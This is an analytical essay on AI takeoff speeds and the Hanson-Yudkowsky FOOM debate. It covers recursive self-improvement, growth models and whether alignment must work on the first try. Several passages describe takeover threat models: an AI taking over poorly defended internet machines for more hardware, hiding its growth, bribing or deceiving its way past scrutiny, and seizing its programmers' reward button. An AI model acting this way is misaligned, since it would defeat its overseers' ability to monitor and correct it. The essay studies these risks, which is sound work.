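# Fast takeoff, recursive self-improvement and the claim that AI alignment must work on the first try

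## What a hard takeoff is and what counts as a second try

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Like most engineering, it has so far relied on trial and error. When a system misbehaves, its developers work out why and change the next version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that this will stop working once an AI is able to take control of the world from humanity, because nobody could then correct a mistake in its goals. He concludes that the first attempt to align such an AI must succeed, and calls it the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he founded. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

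Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His example comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, researchers built most networks around the sigmoid, a fragile function that passes training signals poorly through many layers, before settling on the ReLU, which is just max(x, 0) and works far better. Nobody died because this took decades, but he worries that the builders of the first dangerous AI will be using similarly fragile methods and won't have decades to find better ones.

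*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the usual reason for thinking that the speed of AI progress affects whether alignment must work on the first try. If AI goes quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, researchers need to have the theory of alignment ready beforehand, without experiments. If the transition is slow, they can test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, Clara Collier concludes that even fairly fast progress would give humanity more than one shot, provided it was continuous. She also reports that Yudkowsky, responding to a draft of the review, said his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Their disagreement is hard to judge partly because "fast takeoff" and "more than one shot" can each mean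 several things.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper of Good's and to Alan Turing's remark in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building the first such machine early. He added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under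 control, a condition that people who quote him often omit.

The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the argument in steps in *The Singularity* (2010). Human-level AI leads to AI more intelligent than any human, which leads to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends mostly on the last step, which assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems at all and that a more intelligent designer produces a correspondingly more intelligent design. Chalmers made an exception for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. He allowed "within decades" for each of these two steps, so Good's mechanism does not fix a timetable, and the claim that the explosion would take weeks or days needs further premises.

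### The debate and its record

Yudkowsky supplied such premises in late 2008, in a long exchange of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed MIRI), which he had founded in 2000 to build a superintelligence. By 2008 he had come to see advanced AI as a grave danger, and he was working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way.

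The standard record of the 2008 debate is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It opens with Hanson's post of 12 November 2008 and collects the exchange with some of the two men's comments, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI added a good deal of later material: the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report by Yudkowsky. Some arguments in the book therefore date from 2011 and 2013 and were not part of the 2008 debate.

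Hanson, like Yudkowsky, took the possibility of very fast growth seriously. He had modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do skilled work, and in that model world output doubled in months, compared with decades at present. But he doubted that one machine or one team would pull away from everybody else. Yudkowsky complained in an early comment that Hanson should have titled a post "Local vs. Global Takeoff", a title that would also have suited much of their exchange.

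### Four properties that can come apart

A takeoff is the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff is one too fast for people to respond to while it happens. The debaters' slang for it was FOOM. The term usually implies more than speed. In the scenario Yudkowsky (2013) describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the takeoff also breaks with the earlier trend, happens inside a single AI, and is driven by that AI learning to use its intelligence to become more intelligent. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more hardware, and becomes clever enough to invent new technology for itself before the easy gains run out.

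Even people who know the subject well conflate these ideas. Collier wrote in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, that her drafts had tried to separate FOOM, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity. She said she had then published the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was inaccurate.

Takeoff speed is how long the passage takes, but any description of it has to specify what is speeding up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the pace at which AI capabilities improve from the pace at which they transform the economy. Capabilities could improve much faster than the economy changes if the acceleration happened inside AI laboratories, before much deployment. A takeoff could also be fast without self-improvement. If a great deal of spare computing power existed when the first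 human-level AI arrived, its owners could run a huge number of copies at once.

Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, and a discontinuity is a jump far larger than the earlier trend would predict. Continuous progress may still be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but nobody would want to ski down. In the forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and between one and twelve more months to become far better than people at nearly everything. Davidson assumed no discontinuities, and in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* he wrote that the first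 stage could take less than a year.

Progress can also be discontinuous without transforming the world quickly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of heavier-than-air flight, where the Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession, partly because so few other people were working on the problem. Aeroplanes still took decades to matter much to most people. The progress was also not recursive, because aeroplanes do not design new aeroplanes.

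A takeoff is local when it happens inside one AI or one project and leaves everyone else behind. Hanson's example of an extremely unequal outcome is life on Earth, where one form of life seems to have slowly erased every trace of any other. He thought farming and industry had produced much less inequality between competitors, mainly because information about them leaked. A lead in AI could also grow slowly, without any jump. If building the strongest systems has very high fixed costs, most competitors may never enter.

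Recursion means that improvements lead to further improvements. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself or its successors, but the loop can extend well beyond one machine. Hanson began the debate with tools across a whole economy that help to improve one another. Such loops contribute to ordinary growth, and he thought most bursts of mutual improvement soon run out. He also gave the example of a single team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his group build better tools. The group was years ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count as a test, because the group's work improved its own abilities too slowly.

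We can therefore predict little from recursion alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where the gains fizzle out or only multiply the pace of progress by some factor. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems improve their own methods of improvement, success over a few generations does not show that the gains will keep compounding. The growth equations that distinguish a fizzle from an explosion were a large part of Yudkowsky's case in 2008.

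*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, divides the subject into four questions similar to these and uses them to compare the public views of Yudkowsky, Hanson and Paul Christiano. Christiano is an alignment researcher who became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does feedback from AI to AI research produce an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No |
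| Is there a jump near human level, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No |
| How fast does the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months |
| Are there many AIs of comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all expect change that is fast by ordinary standards. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on the explosion and with Hanson on the other two yes-or-no questions, so refuting FOOM in the 2008 sense would leave much of Christiano's forecast intact.

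### What a retry requires

The phrase "second try" needs the same treatment. The test below is a device for comparing the arguments, and none of the debaters set it out in this form. After a failure, people have a retry only if:

1. they survive it, with enough control over events to make another attempt;
2. they notice it;
3. they learn something from it that holds for the next system;
4. they have time to act on what they learned.

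All four hold for some accidents in aviation. Occasionally an airliner runs off the end of a runway because its crew abandoned a takeoff too late. The industry survives the accident and is almost certain to notice it. The lessons carry over because other crews fly similar aircraft from similar runways, and the industry has years of flying ahead in which to change training and procedures. *Takeoff Safety*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, has sections on past overruns, the statistics and the lessons learned.

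The fourth condition can fail by itself during a single aircraft takeoff. BCA's *Rethinking V1* (2021) quotes the regulators' definition of V1, the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to brake and still stop within the available distance. If a fault appears just after V1, the crew members are alive, have seen the warning and know that braking stops the aircraft, but not enough runway is left. V1 is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose its most critical engine and still get safely into the air, so the crew can continue the takeoff instead. It is much less clear what an AI project could do instead of stopping.

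Each property of a takeoff threatens a different condition. Speed reduces the time available, and it matters relative to the correction time, which is the time needed to notice a failure, understand it and fix it. If the correction time is six months, Davidson's three-year stretch has room for about six corrections in a row, while his last stage of one to twelve months has room for two at most and possibly none. A discontinuity threatens the third condition, since lessons from one system may not hold for a very different successor. Locality affects survival, because a world with many comparable AIs might be able to contain one that goes wrong. Whether people notice a failure depends on how much of the process outsiders can see and on whether the AI is hiding what it can do.

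A retry needs all four conditions. A slow takeoff would supply the time, but it would not by itself show that people would survive the failure of an AI strong enough to overpower them, so Yudkowsky could give up the fast takeoff and keep his conclusion. His critics can point out that MIRI's essay grants that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems whose failures are harmless. By its own account, then, there will be many retries before the critical one, and much depends on how much people learn from them.

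## The 2008 case for a fast and local takeoff

Yudkowsky made his case for FOOM mainly in four posts between 1 and 5 December 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint with the replies. He expected FOOM to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and to leave one AI able to produce technology that would take people decades to develop. His example was molecular nanotechnology, or manufacturing with machines the size of molecules. The AI might start by ordering custom proteins online from a laboratory that delivers in three days. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who rejected this scenario objected to its speed, while Hanson doubted that it would happen in one place.

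### An AI that can redesign itself

Engineers design bridges using knowledge of gravity, which came from science. Science came from human brains, which natural selection built. People have greatly improved their knowledge and scientific methods, but they have not been able to use either to redesign the brain. Yudkowsky thought an AI could do the equivalent. Writing a chess program leaves an AI unchanged. But if someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and tackle its next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases like this. The invention of farming does not qualify, because it supported more inventors but did not change how their brains worked.

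Yudkowsky's evidence that minds can get much better without enormous effort came from evolution. In his 2013 report, he pointed out that although natural selection searches blindly, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The human brain is also only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size. He therefore saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns up to the human level, and he doubted that they would begin exactly there. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second, and human reasoning has many known flaws that a designer could correct.

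Hanson accepted that evolution had probably left room for improvement, but he did not see why that would make the improvements easy to find. As he put it, he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

### Reinvested gains

Yudkowsky explained the effect of recursion with bonds. An investor who buys a bond and spends the interest gains the same amount every year. If y is the total gained, t is time and m is the yearly payment, then y = mt, which is a straight line. If the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, the rate of gain depends on the total so far:

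dy/dt = my, with the solution y = e^(mt) when y starts at 1.

This is compound interest. In one of his examples, someone holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the holding grows by about 4% a year and doubles roughly every 17 years.

Reinvesting an improvement once does not produce sustained growth. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, can make itself faster by optimising its own code, but it stays at that speed if it then has nothing left to optimise. To test whether a feedback loop was strong, Yudkowsky imagined a sudden addition to the accumulated total and asked whether the rate of growth would change. He applied this test to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he took to happen every eighteen months. He guessed that the doubling might take nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old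 computers, and seventeen if they had computers from ten years in the future. On those guesses, faster chips were doing little to speed up chip design. Hanson noted that a chip expert, Jed Harris, seemed to disagree.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Let y be the amount of research time the engineers have lived through, and suppose that computing speed grows as e^y. For human engineers, research time is just calendar time, so speed grows as e^t. Engineers running on the chips live faster as the chips improve, and their research time follows

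dy/dt = e^y.

To solve this, rewrite it as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrate both sides. That gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t).

As t approaches C, C − t shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity. A rougher version with whole doublings shows why. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of research take nine calendar months, and the eighteen after that take four and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into thirty-six months.

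Yudkowsky did not think this would happen. He expected physical limits to stop the growth well before infinity. He also pointed out that a ten-year stall in chip technology would still last ten years for the uploaded engineers, though much less time would pass on the calendar. He thought the example missed the most interesting possibility, since its engineers become faster without becoming more intelligent. He meant it to show how much running on computers differs from using them.

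Hanson replied that the model left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. An economy contains many loops like Yudkowsky's. Cheaper transport creates larger markets, larger markets allow more specialised industries, and some of those industries improve transport. With dozens of factors speeding one another up, the economy as a whole has usually grown exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two mutually reinforcing factors and ignores diminishing returns can produce infinite growth. A real FOOM would require a loop much stronger than everything slowing it down.

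Yudkowsky thought that much of what slows an economy, such as regulation, bad incentives and the difficulty of running large organisations, would have no counterpart inside a single mind. Hanson answered that people take the easiest improvements first in any field, and that this is enough to produce diminishing returns. Neither man had measurements of how much an AI would gain by working on itself. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky called this open problem the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that each side write down its assumed growth curve, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

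### Thresholds and spare hardware

In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. At k = 0.9994 the reaction dies out, and at k = 1.0006 it keeps growing. Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor for how much further improvement each improvement to an AI makes possible. A small change in an AI could then have a very large effect if it pushed k past 1.

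Yudkowsky later described three scenarios along these lines:

- **k below 1, a "fizzle".** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. If the return on work is its natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.908, and adding that yield to the original work raises it only to about 6.915.
- **k slightly above 1, a "combustion".** AIs gradually take over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up as they do. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson.
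- **k far above 1, an "explosion".** This is FOOM. The first AI with sustained returns can keep improving itself without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, in the same report, helps to separate the threshold from the speed. When Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out with a delay. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Passing the threshold meant growth would continue, but the delay determined whether people could control it. By the same logic, an AI could be past its threshold and still improve slowly if every improvement needed months of experiments or new machines.

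Yudkowsky thought an AI might cross the threshold just by getting more computers. He imagined one that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended machines on the internet, or earns money to rent more computing power. Even if 10,000 times as much hardware made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years would become five. Every later improvement would also run on all the new machines. Yudkowsky contrasted the growth of human ancestors' brains, about fivefold over some five million years, with an AI that expands onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

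### The soft-takeoff keyhole

Because of these mechanisms, Yudkowsky expected that an AI's self-improvement would either soon stall or run away, which he called going "FOOM". A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need diminishing returns strong enough to prevent a runaway but weak enough to prevent a stall. That balance would have to last as the hardware and design changed and as the AI took on more of its own development. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to pass through it.

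In a comment on the original post, one reader objected that m in dy/dt = my can take any value. No special value separates slow growth from fast growth, so the equation predicts little until someone estimates m. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had said nobody could calculate the course of a hard takeoff, and asked how he could then know that it might take an hour or a day but not six months.

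Yudkowsky answered that even when an asteroid's path is hard to predict, it can be possible to estimate the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. He thought human timescales were a small target too. A 2008 processor could carry out about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he regarded the range between them as a narrow window.

The objection about m seems right, and it extends to other growth laws. The table compares four of them, with y starting at 1 and m set at 5% a year.

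| Rate of improvement | Behaviour | y after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| m | Gains of constant size | 3.5 |
| m√y | Each doubling takes longer than the last | 5.1 |
| my | Each doubling takes the same time | 12 |
| my^1.1 | Each doubling takes less time, and y becomes infinite after 200 years | 18 |

Only the third law is exactly exponential, and Yudkowsky was right that a small change in the exponent completely changes the long-run result. But all four are slow enough for people to follow for decades. So the keyhole is narrow only if an AI's speed of improvement could just as easily fall anywhere from microseconds to geological ages. Another comment under the post gave a reason to doubt this: people do the early work on any AI, and it then depends on the human economy for parts for some time. Development therefore starts at a human pace. It could still speed up quickly, but showing that it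 would requires an argument about the size of the returns, which the keyhole argument doesn't include.

Hanson compared the argument to a bad business plan. An entrepreneur considers many models of future demand and finds that almost all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. The slow cases lose a million dollars and the fast ones earn billions, so the company looks like a good investment even if the probability of fast growth is 0.1%. Investors are sceptical because very few million-dollar investments earn billions, however many models show that they could. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off like this, but said that Microsoft and Google had, so no universal law of diminishing returns could rule it out. Hanson said he had never claimed that nothing grows explosively, only that being able to model explosive growth is weak evidence that it will happen.

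### Architecture or content

Yudkowsky expected the fastest part of the takeoff to begin once an AI understood the theory of AI as well as human researchers do. It could then rewrite the field's standard textbook and its own entire design. He thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on a few deep insights. He often supported this view by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person, so he concluded that a mind's design must matter far more than brain size.

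Hanson thought a system's content mattered more than its architecture. The architecture is the small number of features on which everything else depends. By content he meant the many small, separable features, including the system's knowledge and what it has learned to pay attention to. In AI research, he saw the same few architectural ideas endlessly recombined in systems that contained almost no knowledge. He therefore admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless. He suggested replacing all the English words in an AI with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would turn out to contain almost no knowledge about the world.

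If Hanson was right about content, an AI could not get far by thinking alone, because it would have to collect much of the knowledge that other people and systems already had. He also tried to quantify the insights that FOOM would take. Suppose a project finds twenty deep ideas in a row, each of which doubles the system's effectiveness and makes it just able enough to find the next. The system would then be about a million (2^20) times more effective, which he thought was "nowhere near enough". He estimated that to go from unimportant to able to take over the world, an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or at least sixty doublings. Doing so within a week would require doubling about every three hours.

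Yudkowsky did not recognise this as his forecast. He expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to the critical point. From there it would need two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology, and more would follow. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the same figure that Hanson had dismissed, but the two men were measuring different things. Hanson meant a total capacity to get things done, similar to economic output. By that measure, an AI able to defeat billions of people had to be billions of times as productive as one person. Yudkowsky thought an AI could win with a much smaller advantage if it used it to invent the right technology. Hanson's arithmetic is therefore a weak objection to Yudkowsky's scenario. Hanson also asked what evidence there was for a long series of powerful insights, close enough together that each would lead to the next. This was harder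 to answer, and Yudkowsky had little to offer beyond the comparison with chimpanzees.

### Why one AI would pull ahead

Yudkowsky had a separate argument for why the growth would happen in a single AI, which began with generality. A human skill such as biological research depends on many mental abilities working together, much as making a toaster depends on a whole economy. He thought an AI that could replace a biologist but learn no other job would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. So he did not expect a world of narrow AIs that could match human abilities only as a group.

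He also thought AIs would find it hard to share what they learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language", even if both run the same code, and different designs would make the problem worse. In 2008, nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Programmers might reuse a collection of examples, but their program had to learn from it afresh. Improvements to one AI's code would be similarly hard to transfer to an AI with different code. Two AIs that understood AI theory might get around this by explaining their ideas to each other, but he thought each would by then be capable enough to start a hard takeoff by itself. An AI's gains would therefore stay within it and compound, and if its goals were wrong, nobody could correct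 them afterwards.

Hanson replied that most technologies start out in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on one that later seems obvious. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. The variety of AI designs in 2008 showed how young the field was. Researchers who wanted to publish papers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers would have more. He asked readers to imagine a large community of developers with paying customers, mostly common standards and a growing stock of shared content. In that setting, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get far ahead of the others.

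Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would still hold if the FOOM took two years. Hanson pointed out that if other people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

### How the predictions have fared

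The most detailed attempt to score the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online post from 2023. It covers only predictions on which there was strong evidence by then, and compares how much the fifteen years after the 2008 debate would have surprised each man's followers. By that standard, Yudkowsky did better on two predictions. Cyc produced little, and AI advanced far ahead of attempts to copy human brains into software. Hanson had thought brain copies slightly more likely to come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also counts this against Hanson, and suggests it makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008.

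Hanson did better on the predictions closest to the dispute over locality. Developers settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text. Developers routinely build on networks that others have trained, and they can sometimes combine two related networks just by averaging the numbers that make them up. So the incompatibility Yudkowsky relied on has mostly gone. A company can still keep its best work secret, which some people worried about AI safety want, according to the post, but secrecy is a different barrier from the one he described.

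Computing power also turned out to matter much more than Yudkowsky had expected. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer from that year, or even from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human one. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that succeeded largely because its makers trained it on graphics chips, which let them make it far larger than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. The need for so much computing power makes it much less likely that a small team with a clever idea would suddenly overtake everyone. It also weakens the argument from spare hardware, because, as Yudkowsky himself wrote, an AI already using a huge share of the available hardware could not go FOOM just by adding a hundred times as much.

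The evidence on human knowledge is less clear. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, became better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky saw this as strong support for his view that a good architecture can do without accumulated human skill. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to work without much accumulated knowledge. Language models have since become the most general AI systems, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Google's paper on one of them, PaLM 2, lists eighteen people who worked on data, more than it lists for architecture.

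Yudkowsky has also claimed that language models support his position, because a fairly simple architecture turned out to handle many subjects. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear prediction of this in the debate. It leans towards Hanson on the related question of whether progress would come from a few big ideas or many small ones, and cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through a hundred small changes.

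*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson a little ahead overall, but says that someone who gave Cyc enough weight could call the result a draw. One commenter complains that the post interprets Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted. Both men wrote loosely enough for this to be a serious problem, and the exact score probably doesn't matter much. The errors about shared designs and computing power matter more, because Yudkowsky's case for locality depended heavily on both. The industry in late 2026 also fits Hanson's picture better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models among the most capable, and the best freely downloadable models are some months behind.

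The score is much weaker evidence about whether a self-improving AI would take off. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a scenario in which researchers with only partial insight use a great deal of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. But he ruled out the AI then continuing past the most intelligent people at the same smooth pace, without coming to understand its own workings and without an intelligence explosion. A 2023 review could not test that prediction, because AI was not yet doing much of the research at the companies that build it.

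## How the debate moved from a fast takeoff to no second chance

A forecast of FOOM describes how quickly an AI gains power. Yudkowsky needed further premises to conclude that a mistake in the AI's goals would be permanent. He had stated that conclusion before the debate began, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he had drafted by August 2006. He wrote that someone "must get Friendly AI right on the first try" (Yudkowsky, 2008).

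That sentence is part of an argument about what he called the first-mover effect. The future of intelligent life on Earth might depend mostly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as self-improvement that sustains itself. His precedent was humans, who are very close to chimpanzees in evolutionary terms but crossed a threshold slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology. A first-mover effect would make the task smaller in one way, since the builders would have to succeed only once and in one place. But they would have to do it before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

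Yudkowsky made an exception for slower growth. Without sharp jumps in intelligence, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly. He described a world in which a badly built AI could do damage but not destroy everything, researchers would copy one another's successes, and the law could penalise anyone whose AI caused harm. Such a society could learn by trial and error because it would survive its mistakes. But he thought sharp jumps were likely and preferred to prepare for them, because a plan designed for slow growth would fail catastrophically if a first mover appeared.

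The argument from a fast takeoff to a permanent mistake has roughly four steps: people would have no time to react, nobody outside the project could stop the AI, test results from a weak AI would not hold for a strong one, and nobody could change the strong AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed most of these steps in their debate but never set them out in order.

### No time to react

Yudkowsky wrote at the end of "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (a post of 3 December 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) that people can't count on warning or on time to react. His example was an accident that makes a sphere of plutonium "prompt critical". Such a reaction doesn't depend on the delayed neutrons that slowed Fermi's reactor, so its output can double in a tenth of a second even with k at 1.0006.

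At that k, each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the one before. After n generations the output has grown by a factor of 1.0006^n, so the number of generations in one doubling is

n = ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155.

The delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second. Without them, each generation would last less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so more than a thousand would fit into a tenth of a second. In three seconds, the output would double thirty times and grow about a billionfold.

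The length of each round of improvement is therefore what matters for AI, and we can't learn it from the reactor. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 chapter that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. But an AI may have to do more than think to improve. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.0006 others on average. The pace then doubles in about 19 hours if a round takes a minute, but in more than three years if a round includes a day of experiments.

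So the example shows that a process made of tiny steps can leave no time to react, but not that AI will be such a process. Yudkowsky was fairly careful here. He said we are past the point where we can "definitely count on" having time, which is a claim about what a safe plan may assume. In the chapter, he gave three reasons for assuming arbitrarily large jumps: the assumption was the cautious one, it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand, and he thought large jumps were probable. Only the third is a forecast, so a slow takeoff would not refute the other two.

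In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) made the point about time more useful by comparing the length of the takeoff with the time needed for correction. They wrote that the first AI able to do AI research as people do might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures.

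Yudkowsky made a different argument in the next paragraph of the 2008 post. He wrote that people can't trust to luck and "later correction" on problems where one mistake can mean instant death. A mistake that kills everyone allows no correction, even if it takes ten years to unfold. He had shifted from how much time people would have to whether anyone would survive, without saying so.

### Nobody outside to stop it

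A shortage of time would matter less if the rest of the world stayed stronger than the AI. Hanson described why Yudkowsky expected otherwise in "Wrapping Up", his post of 7 December, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint in their book. As Hanson understood it, a single AI might grow within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, with "no weak but visible moment" at which other people could destroy it. In the replies printed in the book, Yudkowsky disputes other parts of the post but not this description.

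Five days earlier, Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether an AI could stay hidden. Hanson said that if manufacturing was less local, an AI would find it harder to build the equipment for a takeover undetected. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with even somewhat better social skills than humans could find excuses or bribes for nearly anything. He said most laboratories already ordered their proteins from outside, so one more order wouldn't raise an alarm. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

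Hanson expected outside institutions to keep AI developers in check. He compared an AI to a pit bull, which people should be allowed to raise only if they can pay for the harm it might do to the neighbours. AI developers would also need to be able to pay for harm, perhaps through insurance. They or their insurers would then test for ways the AI could hurt people and slow its development where they were worried. Developers who feared that a rival would succeed first could exchange shares with that rival.

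He acknowledged that this depends on people judging the danger roughly correctly, and he thought Yudkowsky feared that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate it. Another difficulty is that insurance works only for harm that somebody can pay for afterwards, and nobody could collect on a policy after an AI had taken over the world.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that safety methods could not depend on outside checks. Because sharp jumps were possible, he wrote, a method must not assume that programmers can monitor the AI or rewrite its code against its will. Nor could it rely on the threat of superior military force, or on a "reward button" that a cleverer AI might take from them. The one indispensable protection was an AI that did not want to hurt people, and any other defence could only supplement it.

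This standard is very demanding, and a sharp jump is a good reason to adopt it. But Yudkowsky immediately added that nobody should make the forbidden assumptions in the first place, because a system that searches for ways around its own security isn't secure. That reason applies to any AI capable of finding a way around its security, whether it took a week or twenty years to become that capable.

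Whether outsiders notice a takeoff depends more on how local it is than on how fast it is. A fast takeoff gives them less time to notice, but a slow one could also stay hidden if the project kept its secrets. An AI that had to trade with the rest of the world to grow would be much harder to hide.

### Tests that may not carry over

Hanson suggested in "Friendly Projects vs. Products" that if every project took the danger seriously, developers would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values, and slow development enough to keep track of it. He therefore saw the main problem as the minority of project leaders who were most biased about the risk. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he knew why testing wasn't a solution, and gave his reason as "context not i.i.d."

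IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", a standard assumption in statistics. It means that the cases in a test come from the same source as the cases that matter later, and that one case doesn't influence another. If a system fails in 1% of situations, its chance of passing 300 independent tests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if a system passes all 300, its failure rate is probably below 1% in situations like those in the tests, but it could be higher in new kinds of situations.

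Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter illustrates this with a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tested the network, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers were right to hold back photographs for testing, but those photographs had the same flaw as the ones used for training.

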